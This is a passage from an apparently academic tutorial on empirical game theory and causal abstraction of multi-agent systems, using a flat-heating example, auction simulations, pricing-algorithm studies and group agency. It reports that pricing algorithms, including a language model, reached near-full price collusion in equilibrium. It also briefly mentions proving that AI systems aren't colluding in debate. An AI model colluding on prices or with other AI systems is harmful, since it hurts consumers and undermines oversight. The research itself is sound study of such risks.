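| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Bidding 0.7 is the worst choice in every row. If nobody bids 0.7, bidding 0.3 is best in every row that remains, so the only equilibrium is for all three bidders to bid 0.3. In a version with five bidders, all bidding 0.3 is not an equilibrium, because each gets 37.6 but one who switches to 0.5 gets 39.2.

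The number of policy combinations grows quickly with the number of players and policies. Ten interchangeable players with ten policies each have 92,378 combinations. Checking whether one combination is an equilibrium takes much less work, because the analyst only has to simulate what happens when a single player switches policy. That requires at most 90 further combinations, even if the players aren't interchangeable.

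Analysts can also estimate payoffs they haven't simulated. Averaging the payoffs for 0.3 and 0.5 in the top row gives an estimate of 47.85 for a bidder who bids 0.4, while simulation gives 50.48. More sophisticated methods fit a statistical model to the whole table. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (Gatchel and Wellman, 2026) fits one model to a whole family of games in which players have private information, and uses it to help design the rules of the game.

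### How many simulations are enough

An average over too few simulations can make a combination look like an equilibrium when it isn't one. Wellman and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated auction games. With 100 simulations per combination, they found many spurious equilibria, and the number fell steadily as they increased the simulations to 1,000.

Suppose every payoff in the table is within e of its true value. The gain from switching policy is the difference between two payoffs, so its estimate can be off by up to 2e. In a true equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the estimated gains are at most 2e. An analyst who accepts every combination of policies with estimated gains of up to 2e will therefore find all the true equilibria, along with some combinations that are only approximately stable, in which an agent could gain up to 4e by switching.

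A standard bound gives the number of simulations r per combination that makes all the payoffs this accurate with 95% probability:

r ≥ c² ln(40N) / (2e²),

where N is the number of payoffs in the table and c is the range of payoffs a single simulation can produce. Imagine a simulator of the flat with random weather, where a tenant's loss in one run can be anything from 0 to 40. The table has eight payoffs. A tenant gains 3 by switching on when the other device is off, and errors below 1.5 in each payoff can't reverse this. Guaranteeing that accuracy takes about 2,050 runs per combination. If electricity cost 3.9 instead of 1, the gain would be only 0.1, and the same guarantee would take about 1.8 million runs.

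These guarantees are pessimistic. In a small auction with two bidders and 20 simulations per combination, even a tighter bound that also accounts for how much the payoffs vary guarantees only that each estimated payoff is within 5.63 of the true one. The largest true payoff is 5.68. Yet the equilibrium that Wellman and colleagues computed from the estimated table was almost exact, since neither bidder could gain more than about 0.01 in true payoff by deviating from it.

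Bootstrapping gives a more useful estimate. The analyst draws 20 payoffs at random from the original 20 for each combination, allowing repeats, and builds a new table from them. They then work out how much a player could gain in the new table by leaving the old equilibrium. After 50 repetitions, the median gain was 0.16 and the 95% level was 0.72. The estimate is still too cautious here, but it is much closer than 5.63, and bootstrapping needs no further simulations.

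### Policies missing from the table

More simulations don't help if the table leaves out an important policy. Analysts measure this problem with regret, the most that any player could gain by switching policy. An equilibrium of the table has zero regret when we consider only the policies in the table, so we also need to consider policies outside it to detect the problem.

Adding policies can increase regret before reducing it. Wellman and colleagues give an example with two players and four policies. The first three pay 1, 2 and 3 respectively, whatever the other player does. The fourth pays 4, 6, 8 and 4 against policies one to four. An analyst who includes only the first policy finds an equilibrium with a regret of 3, because switching to the fourth would raise a player's payoff from 1 to 4. When the analyst adds the second policy, both players use it and the regret rises to 4. Adding the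 third raises it to 5, and adding the fourth reduces it to 0.

Double oracle avoids this trap by always adding the best response to the current equilibrium, which here is the fourth policy. When the best response is too hard to calculate, an analyst can train one by reinforcement learning. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, does this and also lets the analyst choose which mixture of opponents to train against. Training only against the current equilibrium can produce a policy that does well against it but badly against other opponents. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to improve the rules for choosing the mixture.

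A search for best responses can miss an important equilibrium even if it computes them exactly. Suppose the tenants choose every month, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the search starts with "always on" as the only policy. Each tenant gets −50. Against a flatmate who always runs their device, staying off until the first breach gets −61, so the search never adds that policy and stops at "always on" with zero regret. But it would also be an equilibrium for both tenants to use this conditional policy, and each would then get −40. Low regret is good evidence that the analyst has found an equilibrium, but it doesn't show whether better ones exist.

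### Would firms choose algorithms that collude?

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, used the method to study whether pricing algorithms will learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, a question that interests competition regulators. In a well-known earlier simulation, two identically configured algorithms learned to do this after about 1.5 million rounds. Real firms can't wait that long and may not choose the same algorithm. Luo and colleagues therefore asked which algorithm a firm would choose if its rival were choosing too.

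Two firms sell similar products and set prices at the same time in every round. Their payoffs are their profits. Luo and colleagues measure collusion on a scale from 0%, where the firms earn the profits of ordinary competition, to 100%, where they earn the profits they would make by acting as a monopoly.

They first trained 1,000 policies with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how valuable each price is in each situation. They then selected three groups:

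- policies that colluded little with their training partner;
- policies that colluded with their partner but did badly against a rival that exploited them;
- policies that colluded and also did well against such a rival.

Each group could learn quickly, moderately or slowly after deployment. Adding a fast learner that started from random estimates gave ten options. To fill in one payoff table, Luo and colleagues drew a policy for each option and had every pair of policies play from 100 starting points. They did this for 40 tables and evaluated profits after 10,000 rounds, which is about three months if firms change prices every 15 minutes.

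When both firms had a production cost of 1, collusion reached about 70% in an equilibrium where both chose a fast learner from the exploitable group. In a mixed equilibrium, collusion reached about 50%. Collusion declined when both costs fell to 0.8, because undercutting the rival became more profitable. When only one firm had the lower cost, collusion did not persist, because that firm did better by competing. In the earlier simulation, collusion was 75.9% with an even larger difference in costs, but both firms had to use the same settings.

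The study also shows how much an omitted policy can matter. The option behind the 70% equilibrium had zero regret in the original table. When Luo and colleagues added versions of the algorithms that started with lower estimates of the value of cooperation, its regret rose to 0.0102, more than the random starter had in the original table (0.0081). The new equilibria consisted of policies that are hard to exploit, and collusion decreased.

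Something similar happened with UCB, an algorithm that favours prices that have done well or been tried only a few times. UCB policies colluded more than Q-learning policies when they played only each other. But when Luo and colleagues added the random Q-learning starter, that starter entered the equilibrium, even though most Q-learning options outperformed it.

They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini over 50 rounds with four price levels. The six options differed in whether the prompt gave strategic advice and what history of play it included. Both pure equilibria came close to full collusion, while the model with no advice and no history usually charged the competitive price. The four options outside these equilibria had regrets of 0.047 to 0.059, with margins of error below 0.01. These margins are small enough to separate the four fairly securely from the two equilibrium options, but not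 to rank them against each other. Adding a seventh option could still change the equilibria.

### Using several models of the same situation

Wellman and Mayo (2025) argue in *Navigating in a Space of Game Views* that the idea of a single game to be solved is a convenient fiction. Analysts must decide how far ahead to look, whom to include and how much detail to keep, and in general nobody can calculate the best combination of these choices. It is much easier to generate several models, called game views, and use the solution of each to construct the next. One view may be strong where another is weak.

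For the flat, one view could cover a single month and another an open-ended tenancy. The first predicts that both devices run, while the second also allows an equilibrium where patient tenants keep them off. The disagreement is useful because it shows that the modeller needs to find out whether the tenants expect to go on living together.

### Language models inside the simulation

Several studies from 2026 use language models as the simulated players. *Game of Phones* simulates conversations between phone scammers and "baiters" who try to waste the scammers' time, then calculates the equilibrium mixture of tactics for each side. In *CoopEval*, the players choose which language model will play a social dilemma for them. *Game Arena* uses recorded matches to rank models at Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles, and its method stops a model from ranking highly just by winning the easy matches.

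An equilibrium in a table like CoopEval's describes which model a person should choose. It doesn't imply that the models themselves play equilibrium policies, and they often don't. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargaining over supplies took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with an equilibrium prediction of 1.25. They seemed to understand the problem but relied on simple rules of thumb. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models in a bidding game settled near the outcome with the highest total payoff instead of the Nash equilibrium. Their prompt had suggested low bids as a signal of cooperation, so this is better evidence that models follow advice than that they discover cooperation themselves.

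Language models can also define the game. *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) simulates nine farming households along the Amu Darya river in Central Asia for 100 years. Upstream farmers take water first, leaving the rest for the farms and fish downstream. The language models correctly identified that neighbouring farmers were in a game over water, but reduced each farmer's choice to a "high" or "low" number of fields. When asked to choose these numbers from 0 to 10, they never used 0 for "low". Downstream farmers therefore kept paying to irrigate fields that had no water, and in several runs the poorest household ended with a debt of 3,874.

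An expert then replaced these games with ones in which farmers could choose any number of fields from 0 to 10. The payoffs were income from crops and fish minus costs, and conventional software found the equilibria. The poorest household's final debt was now only 246. When the expert added a tax on water use to the payoffs, the poorest household finished with savings of 4,042.

Changing the prompt was a less reliable way to change the farmers' preferences. Shi and colleagues report that instructions to be altruistic consistently left the poorest household better off than instructions to be selfish. But in their own results, when the model gpt-oss-20b played the games that language models had written, the poorest household ended at −3,122 under the altruistic prompt and −895 under the selfish one. All these comparisons are between simulations, so they show how sensitive the results are to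 the payoffs, but not how real farmers would respond to a tax.

In the pricing study, Luo and colleagues could assume that firms want profit, but the irrigation study needed an expert to say what the farmers wanted. Similarly, a simulator of the flat could predict a temperature of 20 degrees, but someone would still have to say how much A minds that temperature.

### What a utility number means

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used choices between gambles to show what such numbers can mean. They assumed that a person can rank any two gambles and that these rankings never form a cycle. If the person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z must be as good as Y. If they prefer X to Y, they must also prefer a gamble with a 50% chance of X to the same gamble with Y in place of X, and likewise for any other probability above zero. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they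 were maximising the average value of some utility function.

For example, A's payoffs are −1 when only the heater runs, −4 when both devices are off and −16 when only the cooler runs. The −4 means that A is indifferent between having both devices off and a gamble with an 80% chance of the heater alone and a 20% chance of the cooler alone, because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−16) = −4. If A needed a 90% chance of the heater alone to accept the gamble, −4 would be wrong.

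We can choose any zero and unit for A's payoffs, as we can for temperature. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change A's choices between gambles. It also preserves the ratios of differences, so the step from −16 to −4 stays four times as large as the step from −4 to −1.

Because the unit of each person's payoffs is arbitrary, the theory gives no way to compare one person's payoffs with another's. The landlord who maximised the sum of the tenants' payoffs kept both devices off. Multiplying A's payoffs by 10 describes A's preferences equally well and leaves the tenants' equilibrium unchanged, but the landlord's best choice becomes running the heater alone. The total is then −26, compared with −44 for both off and −55 for both on.

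### Why behaviour doesn't settle preferences

People rarely offer modellers a convenient set of gambles. The alternative is to infer preferences from ordinary behaviour, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that the problem has far too many solutions. Suppose the world moves between a finite number of states. Let P be the matrix of probabilities for moving between states under the observed policy, Pₐ the matrix if the agent always took some other action a, R the list of rewards for being in each state, and γ the discount factor. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

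(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state, so the condition says that no other action leads to better states on average. If R is the same in every state, all states have the same long-run value and the left side is zero, whatever the agent did. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour (the same emptiness that makes it possible to call a wired-up heater an agent). Ng and Russell suggested preferring simple rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives a definite answer, but it is the modeller's preference for simplicity that rules out the other rewards, because they fit the behaviour equally well.

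In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved how much an agent's policy leaves undetermined about its reward, for agents that randomise in a known way and choose better actions more often. Even if we know such an agent's whole policy in one environment, we can still choose one number freely for each state when working out its reward. If we also see the same agent in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor, we can determine the reward up to a constant. This method relies on changing the circumstances, like the test for agents that involves rewiring the heater.

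The theorem assumes that we know how well the agent pursues its goals. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that without this assumption, we can't infer the agent's rewards from its behaviour alone. For example, someone who always picks the best action for one set of rewards behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst action for the opposite rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this. In practice we assume that people are roughly competent at getting what they want, which is usually sensible, but we can't infer it from their behaviour.

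Games require a further assumption about how the players respond to one another. A tenant who runs the heater may be choosing a best response, guarding against the worst case or punishing a flatmate for an earlier breach. Wellman and colleagues note that methods for learning a game from behaviour generally assume that the players act rationally. Even then, some preferences have no effect on behaviour. Suppose A likes the hum of B's cooler, so A's payoff is 12 higher whenever the cooler runs. If A can't influence B, this gives A no reason to use the heater differently. Yet A now gets 7 with both devices on and −4 with both off, and would refuse an agreement to switch them off. An observer could learn this only by asking A or by offering A a choice that affects the cooler.

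### An unknown running cost

Even a smaller gap in our knowledge can change what a modeller should recommend. Suppose we know how the tenants feel about temperature but not how much they mind paying for electricity. We then replace the running cost of 1 with an unknown k, which is the same for both tenants.

| | B: cooler off | B: cooler on |
|---|---|---|
| **A: heater off** | −4, −4 | −16, −k |
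| **A: heater on** | −k, −16 | −4 − k, −4 − k |

If the other device is off, running your own changes your payoff from −4 to −k, a gain of 4 − k. If the other device is on, it changes your payoff from −16 to −4 − k, a gain of 12 − k. The signs of these two gains determine the equilibria.

| Running cost | Best response when the other is off | Best response when the other is on | Equilibria without mixing |
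|---|---|---|---|
| k below 4 | Run | Run | Both on |
| k between 4 and 12 | Stay off | Run | Both on; both off |
| k above 12 | Stay off | Stay off | Both off |

Now suppose we see both devices running. If the tenants are playing an equilibrium of the one-month game, k is at most 12, but we can't tell whether it is above or below 4. Both tenants would be better off by k if they switched off together, so an agreement looks attractive in either case, but the two cases require very different conditions for keeping it.

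With k = 1, each tenant would gain 3 by breaking the agreement, so the agreement needs enforcement. The earlier fine of 5 would raise the cost of running a device from 1 to 6, which makes "both off" an equilibrium. The threat of permanent retaliation can also work if the discount factor is at least 1 − k/4. With k = 8, a tenant who broke the agreement would lose 4, so the agreement needs no outside enforcement. The tenants keep their devices on only because each expects the other to do the same, and one conversation might change that.

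Recording the flat for longer won't help while both devices stay on, because we need to see what a tenant does when the other device is off. If B goes away for a weekend, leaves the cooler off and tells A, then A should keep running the heater if k is below 4 and switch it off if k is above 4. We should repeat the test with the roles reversed, since B's cost may be different.

If A switches the heater off, we also learn that it isn't wired directly to the mains. If the heater stays on, the cause could still be faulty wiring or a tenant who never thinks about the switch. Changing the price of electricity while B is away would help rule these out. Suppose A turns the heater off when the price reaches four times its original level. The running cost is then 4, so k was originally 1.

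Real tenants are less consistent than this, but their inconsistency can help us estimate k. In a common model, the logarithm of the odds of running a device equals λ times the gain from running it, where λ measures how reliably the tenant chooses the better option. Suppose A runs the heater 56% of the time when the cooler is off and 90% of the time when the cooler is on. The log-odds are about 0.25 and 2.2, and the corresponding gains are 4 − k and 12 − k. The log-odds differ by about 2 and the gains differ by 8, so λ is about 0.25 and k is about 3. This calculation uses both percentages, so it still depends on seeing what A does when the cooler is off.

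## When several agents can be modelled as one

Even when all the payoffs are known, a game can have too many players for a modeller to solve it. Modellers usually respond by treating a firm, a household or a country as one player, judging that disagreements inside it don't matter. Causal modellers have a formal test for whether a simple model can replace a detailed one, and we can also apply this test to agents.

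### The test for a valid abstraction

Raising total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease, because the total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which makes heart disease more likely, and HDL cholesterol, which makes it less likely. One diet can raise the total through LDL and another through HDL. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) uses this to explain why experiments with diets that changed total cholesterol, which doctors once thought was an important cause of heart disease, gave contradictory results.

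To check a simple model against a detailed one, we need two translations. One, written τ, turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, for example by adding LDL to HDL. The other, ω, turns each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. We can then predict the effect of an intervention i by two routes. We can carry it out in the detailed model and summarise the result, or translate it and carry it out in the simple model. The simple model passes if both routes give the same answer for every intervention we care about:

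τ(P(i)) = Q(ω(i)),

where P(i) stands for the detailed model's probabilities after i, and Q(ω(i)) for the simple model's probabilities after the translated intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues also require every intervention on the simple model to correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that it describes something a person could in principle do.

Suppose we replace the two switches in the flat with one variable, n = h − c, so that T = 20 + 2n. Setting n to 0 can mean turning both devices off or both on. The temperature is 20 degrees either way, so we can predict it from n, but not the tenants' total electricity cost, which is 0 with both devices off and 2 with both on.

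Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe an election with 99 voters and a campaign that can run two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A simpler model can therefore keep only each group's total vote and the winner. This model passes the test if the only interventions are running or not running the advertisements. If someone could also change one person's vote, it isn't clear which intervention in the simpler model would correspond to that change.

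Beckers and Halpern also show that the original test is too easy to pass. For example, two unrelated models that each have only one possible outcome and no interventions count as abstractions of each other, because we can translate each outcome into the other. To exclude such cases, Beckers and Halpern require the translation to work for every probability distribution over background conditions. They also derive ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it, and require every state of the simple model to correspond to some detailed state.

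They expect a stricter version, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful. Each variable in the simple model summarises a separate group of detailed variables, and the modeller drops any detailed variables left over. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction. In real systems the two routes rarely agree exactly, so *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) allows them to differ by a limited amount. The size of the difference depends on how the modeller measures the distance between outcomes.

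### From parts without agents to agents

In *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2020) asks how parts that aren't agents can make up a system that is one. An ordinary variable depends on the values of other variables, but an agent's choice depends on a model of what its actions will lead to, so changing the model changes the choice. (Mechanism variables express much the same idea.) Adding arrows to an ordinary causal diagram never produces this kind of dependence. Wentworth suggests that abstraction might produce it, if a detailed model without agents can give the same answers as a simpler model with them.

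His example is an outlier detector. Suppose ten thermometers measure the temperature of a flat with small errors, and an alarm goes off if one reading is far from the rest, for example because someone has set that thermometer to 40 degrees. In the detailed model, the alarm compares ten numbers. In a simpler model, it checks the causal diagram and goes off when the arrow from the flat's temperature to a thermometer is missing, since setting a thermometer by hand removes that arrow. This description is only roughly right, because the alarm stays silent if someone sets all ten thermometers to 40.

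The alarm is still not a full agent, because it responds to a change in the causal structure but has no effect on the part it checks. By contrast, a tenant who thinks about how the flat works is part of what they are thinking about, because they operate the heater. Wentworth gives no example with this kind of loop. He also leaves open which models without agents can be abstracted into models with agents, and which questions the simpler models can answer.

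### Agents relative to a goal

Jørgensen and colleagues provide part of such a theory by extending the abstraction test to models with mechanism variables. They first define an agent at a single level, using a utility function over outcomes and a "rationality relation". For every context, meaning a setting of all the other rules in the model, the relation lists the policies that an agent with that utility might choose. If agents choose best responses, these are the policies with the highest expected utility. Other relations could also allow policies that are nearly as good, or those that a particular learning algorithm would reach. A variable is an agent, relative to a utility and a rationality relation, if its policy is on the list in every context.

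A constant utility function fits any behaviour, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if it responds differently to the same observations in at least two contexts. Tenant A meets this condition because A stops using the heater if someone alters it so that it cools the flat, whereas a heater wired to the mains always runs and so doesn't qualify.

The condition is weaker than it sounds. If rewiring the flat always jams the heater's switch, the heater behaves differently in two contexts, so it is a non-trivial agent relative to a constant utility function. The condition excludes things that never adapt, but a claim of agency is informative only if the utility function also rules out some behaviour.

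To compare two levels, the modeller matches each higher-level variable with a separate group of lower-level variables, then translates their values and the rules that govern them. Here, interventions change the rules, and the agents adapt. A game may have several equilibria, so each model gives a set of possible results. The higher-level model is a "mechanised abstraction" if, after every intervention that has a translation, its set of results matches the lower-level set translated into higher-level values. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, each higher-level rule can be produced by some lower-level intervention. A group of agents counts as a collective agent if a valid abstraction represents it as a single agent.

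### What fixed parts cannot add up to

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a limit on when agency can appear at a higher level. Suppose the rules governing some parts never change, whatever happens to the other rules, and the higher-level model loses no information when it summarises what those parts respond to. Then, in a strong abstraction, the variable that represents those parts is at most a trivial agent.

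Because the abstraction is strong, lower-level interventions can produce any context in the higher-level model. The parts follow the same rules in every context, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. The summary preserves the inputs, so the higher-level variable also responds in the same way.

This proof requires the higher-level model to include everything the parts respond to, a condition that isn't explicit in the formal statement. Suppose a wire turns the heater on whenever the cooler is on. A higher-level model could leave out the wire and instead make the heater's policy depend on the cooler's policy, so that both are "always on" or both are "always off". The model correctly predicts what happens if someone sets either device to either policy. In this model, the heater is a non-trivial agent whose goal is to match the cooler, although its wiring never changes. Similarly,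 Wentworth's alarm seems to respond to the causal structure because the higher-level description leaves out the readings the alarm compares.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help show that AI systems aren't colluding when they are supposed to debate each other. But the proposition doesn't apply to systems that adapt to each other, which seem the most likely to collude.

### Actor and critic as one agent

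The abstraction test also settles whether actor-critic learning can be modelled as a single reward-maximising agent. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents there, but they did not justify their coarser graph, which has only one.

Suppose action 1 leads to state X with probability 0.2 and action 2 leads there with probability 0.7. Otherwise, the system ends up in state Y. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y. The expected rewards are

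- action 1: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- action 2: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

A critic that minimises its squared error will estimate these values, so the actor takes action 2. A single agent that maximised expected reward would do the same. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the expected reward becomes 0.74 for action 1 and 0.34 for action 2. The critic updates its estimates, and both the actor and the single agent switch to action 1.

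Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all such probabilities. A model that keeps the action, the state and the reward but drops the critic is therefore a strong mechanised abstraction of the two-agent model. This justifies using the usual single-agent analysis to find the system's incentives.

The one-agent model relies on an accurate critic. If the experimenter freezes the critic's estimates before swapping the rewards, the actor keeps taking action 2, although the one-agent model predicts action 1. One agent is enough for working out what the trained system will try to influence, but investigating a faulty critic requires modelling the actor and critic as separate agents.

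### The tenants and the landlord

We can apply the same test to the two tenants and the landlord who maximises the sum of their payoffs. The intervention is a change in the outdoor temperature, which replaces the 20 in the formula for T. At 26 degrees outside, the tenants' payoffs are:

| | B: cooler off | B: cooler on |
|---|---|---|
| **A: heater off** | −16, −64 | −4, −37 |
| **A: heater on** | −37, −100 | −17, −65 |

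A does better with the heater off and B does better with the cooler on, whatever the other does. The landlord also runs only the cooler, because that gives the highest sum in the table, −41. At other temperatures, the two models can disagree.

| Outside | Two tenants | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| 14 degrees | Heater only, 16 inside | Heater only, 16 inside |
| 20 degrees | Both on, 20 inside | Both off, 20 inside |
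| 22 degrees | Both on, 22 inside | Cooler only, 20 inside |
| 26 degrees | Cooler only, 24 inside | Cooler only, 24 inside |

The predictions match below 17.25 degrees and above 22.75, and differ everywhere in between. In very hot or cold weather, both tenants want the temperature to move in the same direction, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their conflict. Someone who watched the flat only on hot days could therefore mistake the pair for a single agent.

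A different intervention can reveal the conflict even on a hot day. Suppose it is 26 degrees outside and B starts to prefer 26 degrees inside. B then switches the cooler off, but the landlord would leave it on for A's sake, because the sum is −9 with the cooler on and −16 with it off.

The tenants don't behave like the landlord, but they might still behave like some other single agent. Imagine someone who wants the flat to be at 20 degrees and also enjoys running the devices, with the utility function

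−(T − 20)² + 7h + 7c.

At 20 degrees outside, this person gets 14 from running both devices, 3 from running one and 0 from running neither. At 26 degrees outside, they run only the cooler. Their choices match the tenants' at every outdoor temperature because the flat is a potential game, which means that whenever one tenant flips a switch, this person's payoff changes by exactly as much as that tenant's own.

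If the only interventions are changes in the weather, the quarrelling tenants therefore count as a collective agent, but with a goal that neither of them has. An electricity company that assumed the tenants had this goal might offer them a cheaper tariff, when they need help reaching an agreement.

The abstraction fails when electricity becomes more expensive, because the tenants and the single agent then have different sets of possible results. With a running cost of 6 and 20 degrees outside, the tenants have two equilibria, "both on" and "both off". The same method now gives the single agent a utility of −(T − 20)² + 2h + 2c, and its only best choice is to run both devices.

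Jørgensen and colleagues show that two agents can fail to behave like a single agent even when they have identical goals. In their example, both agents get 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. Either matching pair is an equilibrium, but a single agent would always choose the pair worth 2. Kenton and colleagues' procedure merges agents who share a utility, whereas this test treats them as separate if they choose best responses.

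If each agent instead reasons as a "first mover", assuming that the other will respond to its choice, both choose 1 and count as a single agent. If the tenants both cared about the sum of their payoffs, first-mover reasoning would lead them to keep both devices off. Each would expect the other to make the same choice, giving a sum of −8 with both devices off and −10 with both on. Whether a group is one agent depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

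### Countries as single agents

Jørgensen and colleagues tested their approach on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their own country's pollution and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The interventions reduce a by different amounts for different people, as taxes or campaigns might. The simulation compares three voting rules:

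- Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG): citizens report their utility functions, and the country chooses the level of pollution with the highest total utility. Payments give everyone a reason to report honestly.
- Median voting: the country adopts the median vote.
- Random dictator: a randomly chosen citizen's preferences decide the country's policy.

If payoffs are measured in money, a VCG rule would make the tenants make the same choice as the landlord. The rule keeps both devices off, and in its standard form each tenant pays for the loss that their wishes cause the other. B could get −1 if only B's wishes counted but gets −4, so A pays 3, and B pays 3 for the same reason. Each tenant ends up with −7, which is worse than the −5 they get by quarrelling, unless somebody can return the money without giving them a reason to lie.

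The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. Its predictions come from the Nash equilibrium between the five countries. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in their country's preferences, and tested the model on 500 new interventions. The table gives the average absolute error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution there would be without any intervention.

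| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result is mainly a check on the method. The citizens' utilities sum to a function of the same form, so the countries are known to be exact collective agents, and the remaining error comes from imperfect training. The result for median voting is more informative, because a country was not guaranteed to behave like one agent with this kind of utility.

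The random dictator result is harder to interpret. Once the dictators are drawn, each country behaves exactly like a single agent with its dictator's preferences. But the model has to make one prediction without knowing who will be drawn, so it will make large errors. A fairer test would compare whole probability distributions, as the formal definition does.

The baseline is also weak, since it ignores the interventions. A neural network that predicted pollution directly might do as well as the model with countries as agents. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from treating countries as agents. Jørgensen and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism.

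### Replacing an agent with a summary of its effects

Sometimes a modeller only wants to know what one agent should do, and can simplify the others without merging them. A waiter may need to know how long the food will take, but not how the cook prepares it. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, develop this idea into a method called influence-based abstraction. It finds one agent's best response while the other agents' policies stay fixed:

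1. Choose a set of local variables that includes everything that directly affects the agent's observations and payoffs.
2. Find the outside variables and actions that directly affect the local variables.
3. Find which parts of the local history help to predict these outside influences. Once we know those parts, the rest of the local history should add nothing.
4. Calculate the probabilities of the outside influences given that history, and build them into a local model.

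Oliehoek and colleagues prove that a best response in the local model is also a best response in the full model. The summary keeps all the information relevant to the agent's payoff, however complicated the other agents are.

In one of their examples, a Mars rover can travel more efficiently if a satellite sends it a route. The rover only needs the probability that a route will arrive at each step if none has arrived yet, so it doesn't have to track the satellite's battery or past observations. Suppose there are 10 locations and the satellite has 5 battery levels, which it observes exactly. By their formulas, the full model has 1,000,000 possible states after four steps, while the rover's local model has 60. Working out the probabilities still requires tracking about 50,000 combinations of the satellite's battery level and history.

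The savings can be much smaller, as in another example where two robots search a house for an object. To predict whether the other robot will find the object, one robot may need to remember all of its own past locations and all of the object's. Without further simplifications, the local model is guaranteed to be smaller than the full one only at the first step. Approximate summaries may help in such cases. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) derives limits on how much payoff an agent can lose by using one. These limits are too hard to compute for large problems, but in experiments the summary's prediction errors correlated well with the actual loss.

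Suppose the tenants choose every month, and B threatens to retaliate permanently after any breach. A can then replace B in its model with a record of whether there has been a breach. Unlike a fixed probability that the cooler will run, this record preserves B's threat, so A can still see that running the heater this month will have consequences next month.

The summary stops working if B changes policy, for example because the lease introduces a large fine. Influence-based abstraction therefore gives A's best response to one policy of B's, but it doesn't turn the game into a single-player problem. An analyst looking for an equilibrium must recalculate the summary whenever a change in B's policy changes the influence on A.

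### Whether a group agent needs beliefs and desires

Philosophers often require more of a group agent than predictable behaviour. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a well-known theory of group agents in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives a definition by List that builds on it. Under this definition, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on them. A group's members don't need to share its beliefs or goals. A company can have a sales forecast and a target that no employee believes in or cares about, as long as its procedures use them to determine what the company does.

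Majority voting can give a group inconsistent beliefs even when each member's beliefs are consistent. Suppose three flatmates vote on whether their boiler is old, whether old boilers are dangerous, and whether their boiler is dangerous. The first votes yes to all three. The second thinks that the boiler is old but that old boilers are safe, and the third thinks that old boilers are dangerous but that theirs is new, so both vote no on the last question. The majority view is then that the boiler is old and that old boilers are dangerous, but that this boiler isn't dangerous. List and Pettit use such problems to argue that a group agent needs procedures that keep its views consistent, and that taking a majority vote on each question doesn't always achieve this.

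The two tenants don't meet this richer standard. Their behaviour in different weather matches that of someone who enjoys running the devices, but nothing in the flat represents that desire, and no procedure acts on it. List and Pettit could reasonably object that the behavioural account gives a convenient formula for what the tenants do but doesn't show that they form a single agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues reply that they don't claim to capture everything philosophers mean by agency. They ask only whether treating a group as rational and goal-directed predicts what it will do, which we can test without deciding whether a country or a network of AI systems has beliefs. The two accounts also become more similar as the range of interventions grows, because adapting well to many changes requires a causal model of the environment, which is at least something like having beliefs. The imaginary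 device lover behaves like the tenants whatever the weather, but stops doing so when electricity becomes expensive.

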